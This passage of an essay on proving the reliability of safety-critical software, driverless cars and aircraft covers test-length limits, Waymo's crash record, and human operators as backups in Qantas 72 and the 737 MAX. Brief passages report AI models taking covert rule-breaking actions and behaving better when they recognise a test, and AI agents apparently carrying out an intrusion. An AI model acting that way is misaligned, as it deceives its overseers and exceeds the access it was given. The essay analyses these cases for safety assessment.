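| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (530,000 years) |

Some of these tests are feasible. A reactor shutdown system acts only when something has gone wrong, so its makers can test it by simulating 3,000 emergencies. The last row shows the level that engineers usually quote for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft. Testing to that level is not feasible, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

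### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a target of one chance in a billion that the software fails during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure is weak evidence about the failure rate. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies, which raises the expected wait to 114,000 years.

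Faster testing can help if the system receives inputs rarely. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough to meet the same target. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the method to driverless cars in 2016 for RAND, an American research institute. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, its makers would need

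−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving 24 hours a day at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. Injuries are much easier because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 4 million miles.

Both figures are minimums because they assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20%. The fleet would have to record about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. A safer fleet would need even longer because deaths would be less frequent.

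### Fixing faults and adding versions

Testing normally improves a system because engineers fix each fault they find. In reliability growth models, statisticians fit a curve to the failure rate after each repair and extend it to predict the rate after later repairs.

Testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli show this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. After the second recorded repair, one program failed on about 11% of its inputs, and after the third on 0.26%. The next three repairs together lowered this only to 0.077%. A tester needs an average of about nine inputs to find the next failure at 11%, and about 1,300 at 0.077%.

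Butler and Finelli then extended the fitted curve to the failure rate required for the ten-hour flight. The program would need 23 repairs to reach that rate, and finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also depend on the generous assumption that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. Butler and Finelli quote the statistician Bev Littlewood, who called such techniques "useless in the face of such ultra-high reliability requirements".

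Another approach comes from hardware, where engineers often install three computers and let them vote, so that one broken unit does no harm. The extra units don't protect against a design fault if they all run the same program, as the backup unit on Ariane 5 showed. So some engineers have separate teams write different programs from the same specification. If each program fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. With one input a second, this gives roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Testers could calculate this rate from the failure rates of the individual programs, which are high enough to measure, instead of waiting for the whole system to fail.

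The calculation is valid only if failures are independent, but people do not make mistakes independently. A part of the problem that confuses one programmer is likely to confuse others. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without independence, the failure probability in Butler and Finelli's example could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred per hour.

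A feasible test also cannot establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that all the versions also share any mistake in their common specification. But they report a more favourable analysis by the software researcher Les Hatton, who estimated from Knight and Leveson's data that voting among three versions made failures five to nine times rarer. That is a worthwhile improvement, but full independence would have made failures nearly 500 times rarer at the experiment's failure rates.

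### When a clean record misleads

All these calculations assume that the test resembles actual use. Ladkin and Littlewood require the future mix of inputs to be identical to the past mix, not merely similar. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The manufacturer's records leave out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant to normal operation. If a customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software stops performing its safety function, and nothing in the long record would have indicated this risk.

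People may also not know what the software depends on. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Some conditions are too rare to occur during a test. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure. The formula would then support a claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 11,000 hours, yet it is certain to fail the next day. Running more copies over the same period would not help because none of them would encounter 29 February. Nor are a million copies running for an hour each equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, because a counter that overflows after 65,535 uses will not overflow in any of the short runs.

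Daniels and Tudor conclude that the usual statistical models are unsuitable for most software because it either contains a fault or does not. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that a program will always fail in the same way in exactly the same circumstances, but they argue that probability is still relevant because it is uncertain when those circumstances will arise. This seems right, but it means that a bound on the failure rate is only as reliable as the tester's knowledge of the circumstances, which is usually worst for rare ones.

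*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that each test is independent of the others. In some of its examples, failure-free testing first raises confidence in a system but eventually lowers it. This drop in confidence is plausible because a tester would also see an endless run of successes if every test were nearly a repeat of the last.

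The tester also has to recognise failures and record them properly. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should abandon its planned manoeuvre. In their example, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. A coarse log would not show whether each mistake was a needless intervention or a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors using such logs could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they tried to be cautious.

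A further difficulty is that some AI models can recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published experiments on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

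A braking computer behaves the same way whether or not anyone is assessing it, so its testers only need to reproduce the right conditions. If a model can recognise tests, the assessment is itself a condition that can affect its behaviour. More hours of recognisable testing would estimate more precisely how the model behaves during tests, but testers need to know how it behaves in use.

### Adding evidence from before the test

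The bound for failure-free testing is based only on the test results. That is unrealistic, since nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) recalls that he and Littlewood dealt with this in a 1993 article. They asked how much a period of operation should add to people's existing confidence in a system. For an airliner with a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, the flying before certification added almost nothing to that confidence.

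*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to driverless cars. The method requires only a few modest judgements from an assessor. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car meets its makers' goal of being 100 times safer than the average human driver. For the remaining 10%, the method assumes that the car is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. This is the worst case because such a car fails to meet the requirement but is hard to detect in testing.

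The assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets its makers' goal, which is odds of 9 to 1. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the slightly dangerous one has a 47% chance. Driving that distance without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds, to 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%. This assessor needs 69 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but one who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

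The saving is real, but the driving in this example has raised the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of the case rests on whatever justified the original 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure partly on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers could verify by conventional methods, including formal proof. Under their method, a single death also greatly increases the driving required. After one death, an assessor who began with 90% confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

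### After a software update

Driverless cars and aircraft also change after they enter service. Daniels and Tudor say that after any change to the software, the count of failure-free hours must start again unless engineers can justify keeping the old evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving is needed when that justification is uncertain. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs a further 19 million miles, and at 80% certainty it needs 170 million.

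The last figure is higher than the old version originally needed because the assessor had strong reason to believe that the old version met the makers' goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. The same figures apply if the car stays the same but moves to a different city.

A recent problem with an update affected the Airbus A320 family. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down and lost height. Several people were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus's analysis pointed to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive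 requiring airlines to act before the next flight.

Airlines fixed most of the aircraft by reinstalling an earlier version of the software. The A320 family had by then been in service for more than 35 years, but with many versions of its computers, so its record could not show how the latest one would behave when radiation altered its data. The recall shows the value of monitoring a system after approval, since the manufacturer traced a possible cause and airlines removed it from thousands of aircraft without waiting for a crash.

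### Simulation and very large fleets

Simulation can cover far more miles than road testing. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020 and driven 20 million on the road. Engineers can also make rare dangers more frequent in simulation. If another car cuts in dangerously once in a million miles on real roads, they can simulate this in every mile and divide the resulting crash rate by a million. The answer is correct only if they know how often the event really happens and the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

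Simulation is much better at showing that a system is unsafe than at proving that it is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It passed on 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Rejecting a system with that crash rate does not require 275 million miles of driving. The tests also revealed dangerous situations the researchers had not known about.

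The other reply is to use a very large fleet. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on the same mailing list and asked why anyone would assume a fleet of only 100 cars. He correctly calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Strigini answers that Kalra and Paddock were asking a different question, namely whether a car is safe enough to allow on the road in large numbers. A fleet of 100,000 exists only after someone has decided that it is. He compares this with aviation, where accident statistics show that most large airliners have turned out to be very safe. It is hard to tell at certification whether a new type will be like them or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

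A compromise is to start with a small fleet and allow a larger one only if the small fleet's safety record is good enough. This limits the harm from a bad design, but the early passengers and other road users are still part of the test. Strigini mentions another RAND report, which favoured adopting driverless cars quickly so that their safety benefits would arrive sooner. Whether that is fair to the people exposed in the first years is an ethical question, which mileage data cannot settle.

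### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo now has a fleet large enough to test some of these arguments. On 24 September 2026, it posted results up to the end of June from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with nobody at the wheel. The lack of a driver matters because a test with a trained driver on board measures the car and driver together.

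In its safety data, Waymo compares its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison uses police records from the same areas, weighted towards the districts where the taxis drive most.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
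| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injury crashes with another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | not statistically significant |

Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance. Earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers found similar results. One, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A second, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

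Insurance claims provide a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars, which is evidence that the difference is not just due to people driving older cars.

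The comparisons are still imperfect. Waymo's researchers wrote the main studies, although they used crash reports that federal rules require and published the data for others to check. Many people do not report minor crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury figures using a national estimate that may not fit each city. They could not adjust for the time of day. The human figures also include crashes by drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be a tougher standard. But these errors would have to be very large to account for the whole 82% reduction, so the evidence is strong for injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates.

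The result does not automatically apply to other places, because the comparison excludes freeways and none of the five cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports a similar caution from analysts, who noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Deaths are much harder to assess. Waymo's mileage is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor standard for Waymo, since it includes freeways and country roads.

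A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. It does not rule out a rare failure that kills people without first causing a series of lesser injuries, such as a fault that appears in every car after an update. Waymo assesses each software release before using it, and says it uses its crash record to check that process afterwards. The company and its regulators still have to judge a new release mainly on evidence gathered before it carries passengers.

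## What does a human operator add to a tested system?

Testing and proof leave some failures undiscovered, and an operator may catch some of these before they cause harm. If so, the machine and the person together are safer than the machine alone, and the makers need much less testing to support the same safety claim. How much safety the operator adds depends on what a person can do in the time available.

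### Notice, diagnose, decide, act

To prevent an accident, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it well enough to choose a response, decide what to do, and act. The machine then needs time to respond. All of this must finish before the harm occurs:

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

Suppose a chemical reactor's cooling fails at noon, and the reactor will burst at 12.20 unless it is cooled. An alarm sounds at 12.04. The operator works out by 12.10 that a pump has stopped, and decides by 12.12 to flood the reactor with cold water. Walking to the valve takes two minutes and the water takes another three to work, so the reactor is safe at 12.17. If the alarm had sounded at 12.08, the same competent response would have finished at 12.21, a minute too late.

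John McDermid, who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, writes in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that an operator needs time, knowledge and skill to override a system. The operator must know the system's limits, the consequences of intervening and the surroundings, since an action that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. Skill comes from practice and fades without it, which is a particular problem when the automation normally does the work.

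Operators also need authority, meaning both permission to intervene and a control that works. The pilots at Warsaw had permission to do almost anything but no control that would release the spoilers. A nurse may have a working stop button but need a doctor's approval under hospital rules before using it.

Operators cannot use their authority to intervene in a failure they do not notice. For example, the AI company OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its own AI agents had probably carried out an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion had ended a week earlier.

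McDermid also argues that operators should have knowledge from outside the system, through training or separate sources of information. For example, a judge who receives a computer's recommendation for a prison sentence can compare it with case law. He warns that if everything the operator knows comes from the system, control may be "illusory", and the operator will simply click "OK".

The same applies to physical measurements. A hospital pump might choose insulin doses from a blood-sugar sensor's readings and require a nurse to confirm each one. If the nurse sees only the sensor's reading, a dangerous dose based on a falsely high reading will look correct. A finger-prick test with a separate meter would expose the error. Without such a test, the nurse can still catch a dose that does not match the reading, but safety depends almost entirely on the sensor. McDermid likewise concludes that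 the more the operator's knowledge depends on the system, the more assurance the system needs.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when its computers wrongly pushed the nose down twice. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, in *In-flight upset* (2011), traced this to a faulty sensor unit and a flaw in the software that processed its data.

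The software used the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift, so the flight-control computers lower the nose to prevent a stall. Three units supplied readings of the angle, and the computers normally used the average of the first two and compared all three for consistency. If either of the first two differed sharply from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next readings as valid. The computers could therefore accept a false reading if it was present exactly 1.2 seconds after an earlier one had begun.

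At 12.40 local time, one unit began to send intermittent false values. The autopilot disconnected within two seconds, and the captain took manual control. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. The speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, and nothing else suggested that the aircraft was flying too slowly or too fast. Before the worst of the emergency, the captain had stopped trusting his own display and was flying by the others, which gave him the independent information that McDermid recommends.

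About two minutes later, the computers used a false reading of 50.6° in their calculation. They averaged it with the correct reading from another unit, got 26°, and pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The captain immediately pulled back on his control stick. The aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, then responded normally, and he recovered after it had lost 690 feet. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the aircraft pitched down again, more mildly, and lost 400 feet.

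The crew did not know why this was happening. Fault messages scrolled past too quickly to be useful, and none of those before the first pitch-down indicated a flight control problem. Maintenance staff in Sydney, reached by satellite phone, could not solve the problem either. But the captain could see that the nose was dropping and raise it without knowing about the 1.2 seconds. The crew also recognised that the problem might recur and that a suitable airport, Learmonth, was close.

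They landed there 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. The captain flew manually, descended cautiously in wide circles and avoided the automatic thrust control. In *case study qantas 72*, James Albright, a pilot who analyses accidents, stresses that the crew also tested the controls at a safe height before the approach. If the aircraft had been hard to handle with its flaps and wheels down, they would have found out while they still had room to recover.

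It is harder to say what would have happened with a less able crew. Albright believes that the captain saved the aircraft. The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate, but thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed the aircraft. One of the two functions that lowered the nose was not available at low speed or during an approach, and the other had no effect below 500 feet. After two pitch-downs, the computers would also be expected to switch to a mode in which they could intervene less. Albright thinks the investigators were too kind to Airbus and suspects political pressure, but he offers no evidence of it, and the investigators' technical reasons are persuasive.

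The pilots still mattered. The ATSB relied partly on simulations in which a crew could easily recover from a pitch-down just above 500 feet. It also attributed the limited height loss on flight 72 partly to the crew's prompt action. But the injuries from the first pitch-down happened before a person could complete even a very simple response, so no operator could have prevented them, and seat belts were much more useful protection.

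Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the software in the early 1990s without finding the flaw. The flaw caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours, so a test of feasible length was unlikely to reveal it by chance. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that it is normal for testing to miss such problems, because designers cannot foresee all the conditions in which people will use a system, and that systems work in practice largely because people adapt. Flight 72 supports their argument, although one crew's success does not show how often others would succeed.

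### What a backup does for the failure rate

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures of the automation, and m the probability that the operator fails to prevent harm when one occurs. The accident rate is

λ × m

If the automation fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the operator misses one failure in ten, accidents occur at

10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

An operator who catches nine failures in ten makes accidents ten times rarer and cuts the testing needed by the same factor. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the automation fails less than once in a million hours, its makers would need about 3 million hours without a failure. If they can rely on the operator, they need to show only that the automation fails less than once in 100,000 hours, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours.

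They also need evidence for the figure of one in ten, but this takes much less testing. The same formula applies to people responding to emergencies, so about 30 realistic emergencies (3/0.1), all handled correctly, would support the figure. Simulators can provide those in a few weeks. Two claims at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% confidence that both are true. Raising each to 97.5% would take about 370,000 hours and 37 emergencies, which is still far less testing than 3 million hours.

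This saving depends on m being the right figure for the failures that really occur. Suppose the automation fails because a sensor gives a false reading, and the operator's display uses the same sensor. The operator may then miss nine failures in ten, and the accident rate becomes

10⁻⁵ × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The operator has prevented only a tenth of the accidents, and accidents still occur nine times as often as the makers claimed. To show an accident rate of one in a million hours with this operator, the makers would need about 2.7 million hours of failure-free testing, almost as much as they would need without an operator.

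Most systems will have some failures of both kinds. If a fifth of the failures come from the shared sensor and the operator misses nine in ten of these, but only one in ten of the rest, then

m = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The accident rate is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the shared sensor accounts for almost 70% of the accidents although it causes only 20% of the failures. Simulator sessions that include only a stopped motor or a blank screen will measure m as 0.1 and miss most of the risk.

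An operator can also cause accidents by overriding automation that is working correctly. If this happens once in a million hours, it adds 10⁻⁶ per hour to the accident rate, doubling the original 10⁻⁶. A complete calculation needs to include this term, especially if the automation fails so rarely that most interventions are mistakes.

### How industries credit the operator

Engineers in the chemical industry often use layer-of-protection analysis. They multiply the frequency of an initial failure by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. If a reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred, the reactor bursts about once in 10,000 years.

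Analysts usually assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. This figure normally requires a clear alarm, a written procedure, training and enough time to respond, often at least ten minutes. The alarm must also be independent of the equipment whose failure caused the problem. IEC 61511, the process industry's main standard for safety systems, lets a company claim that a plant's ordinary control system, which generates many of the alarms, reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. A company that wants to claim a larger reduction has to build the system to a higher standard. The limit is sensible because it prevents engineers from claiming that experienced staff would miss only one alarm in a thousand.

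Nuclear engineers estimate human error in more detail. The best-known early method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), appeared in a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. Its standard estimate of the probability that a control-room team has not yet diagnosed a single abnormal event falls from 1 after one minute to 0.1 after ten, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30. Analysts add further probabilities for errors in carrying out the response. The numbers rest heavily on expert judgement, so the overall pattern deserves more confidence than any single value.

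THERP also has a simple way to deal with people who share each other's mistakes. Suppose two operators would each miss a problem one time in ten. If they were independent, both would miss it one time in a hundred. If the analyst judges their dependence to be high, the probability that the second operator misses what the first has missed rises from 0.1 to

(1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55

Both then miss the problem about one time in 18. The formula is crude, but an analyst who uses it must justify any claim that a colleague in the same room, looking at the same screen, is an independent check.

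Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, carmakers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injuries, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and controllability, which is how likely the driver or other people nearby are to avoid the harm. Together, these ratings set a safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The following table shows how controllability changes the level for a hazard with the worst severity and the most frequent exposure.

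| Controllability class | Who can usually avoid the harm | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| **C0**, controllable in general | Practically everyone | None required |
| **C1**, simply controllable | At least 99% of people | B |
| **C2**, normally controllable | At least 90% | C |
| **C3**, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | D |

Assuming that more drivers can cope thus lets engineers take less care with the machine. The standard accepts a test in which all 20 drivers cope as reasonable support for C2. By the usual calculation, this result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 86% of drivers can cope, slightly less than the class requires. Support for C1 would take about 300 drivers with no failures. Few companies would attempt this for every hazard, so the rating tends to depend on judgement. The drivers tested must also resemble the car's future owners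 and not know what is about to happen.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilots that two crashes showed to be wrong. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which brought the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

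Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. On the MAX, they could stop or reverse an MCAS command with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To stop MCAS for good, pilots had to use two cutout switches elsewhere in the cockpit, and they then had to trim by hand.

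The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), examined how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS acting when it should not. Boeing rated this failure as "major" in normal flight, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill, immediately trim away the extra force on the column and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure that included the cutout switches. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed such assumptions.

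The rating affected the design. A major failure could have a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour, while a hazardous one had to be a hundred times rarer, a limit that generally requires two sensors. In 2016, Boeing changed MCAS to work at lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° instead of 0.6°. Pilots assessed the change in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating.

These simulator tests left out much of what a real failure would involve. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose going down. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real aircraft, a false angle of attack also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. Pilots therefore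 had several urgent problems to consider, all caused by the same sensor.

On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. The captain set the cutout switches to cutout, returned them to normal, and set them to cutout again when the problem came back. The crew then trimmed by hand and landed safely.

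On the aircraft's next flight, Lion Air 610, another crew faced the same false reading. The captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first acted, and the pilots used their trim switches more than 20 times over about six minutes. But they did not recognise that the movement called for the cutout switches, and they did not fully counter MCAS's last few commands. The aircraft crashed into the sea on 29 October, killing all 189 people on board.

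Indonesian investigators criticised Boeing for assuming that a crew would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, Los Angeles Times, 2019). Crews did not know that MCAS existed. The timing shows why it is useful to separate reacting to a malfunction from diagnosing it. Both Lion Air captains noticed the change and pulled back within about three seconds. On Qantas 72, a similar response was enough because the false command soon ended. On the MAX, the command kept returning, and a lasting solution required a diagnosis, which took even the successful crew minutes.

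After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that explained to 737 MAX pilots how a false reading could move the stabiliser and told them to leave the cutout switches off. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. According to the preliminary data the NTSB used, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. About half a minute before impact, the pilots briefly trimmed electrically, which suggests that they had turned the switches back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The crew seem to have found the right response but could not complete it in time.

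Crews therefore lost two of the three flights. If they normally lost only one in ten flights with this kind of failure, the probability of losing two or more out of three would be about 3%. Three flights are too few to estimate the rate well, but they are strong evidence against treating pilots as a highly reliable backup.

The crashes had other causes too. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) says that the official Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors. The NTSB stressed that its own report did not analyse the pilots' actions. But Boeing's assessment would have been unsound even with a better crew. A manufacturer that relies on pilots has to allow for the whole range of crews who will fly the aircraft, and for the training and information they will have.

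Meshkati and Philippe's *Public Policy Recommendations from the Control Room of the Three Mile Island* (Belfer Center) compares the crashes with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had recovered from a very similar failure, in which a valve stuck open. The regulator, the reactor's manufacturer and the plant's owner all failed to warn other plants with the same type of reactor. Similarly, the Lion Air crew who landed safely had shown how hard the MCAS fault was to diagnose, but the next crew did not benefit from their experience.

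An operator who prevents an accident also removes the most visible sign that the machine is dangerous. Accident records alone will therefore make the automation look safer than it is, so companies also need to count every failure from which an operator had to recover. Meshkati and Philippe still regard a person with full understanding and control of the system as an essential last defence. Their argument is reasonable, but neither the Lion Air pilots nor the operators at Three Mile Island had that understanding.

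The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond quickly and correctly. It also asked for proper methods to test such assumptions. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design. Nuclear engineers had by then been estimating human error probabilities for about two decades, though their figures were uncertain.

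Boeing could have run a simple but useful test of the MAX assumption by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator and giving them, without warning, a false sensor reading with all its alerts. It would have needed about 30 successful sessions to confirm that crews miss no more than one such failure in ten, but far fewer to find out that the assumption was badly wrong. If half of all crews would fail, five sessions would have a 97% chance of including at least one crew that failed.

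## Why do people often fail as monitors of automation?

The chance that an operator misses a failure depends partly on the automation. If two pilots are equally good after training, but one then flies by hand for ten years while the other mostly watches an autopilot, they will probably not be equally good in an emergency. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can make the person who is supposed to back it up less able to do so. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, but also took examples from cockpits.

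### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and unused skills fade. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new temperature smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too much and makes the temperature swing. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. They also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. The work is also harder than normal operation, because people usually have to take over when the plant isn't running properly.

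Knowledge also fades when it isn't used. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice could replace experience. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation would not have their skills.

A monitor also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the plant was behaving, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks slowly, a controller that keeps the level constant will open the inlet valve a little further every hour. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops.

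Bainbridge claimed that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious point is that judging a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task" for the operator. Companies often install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator then cannot check each decision in time, and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to assess them.

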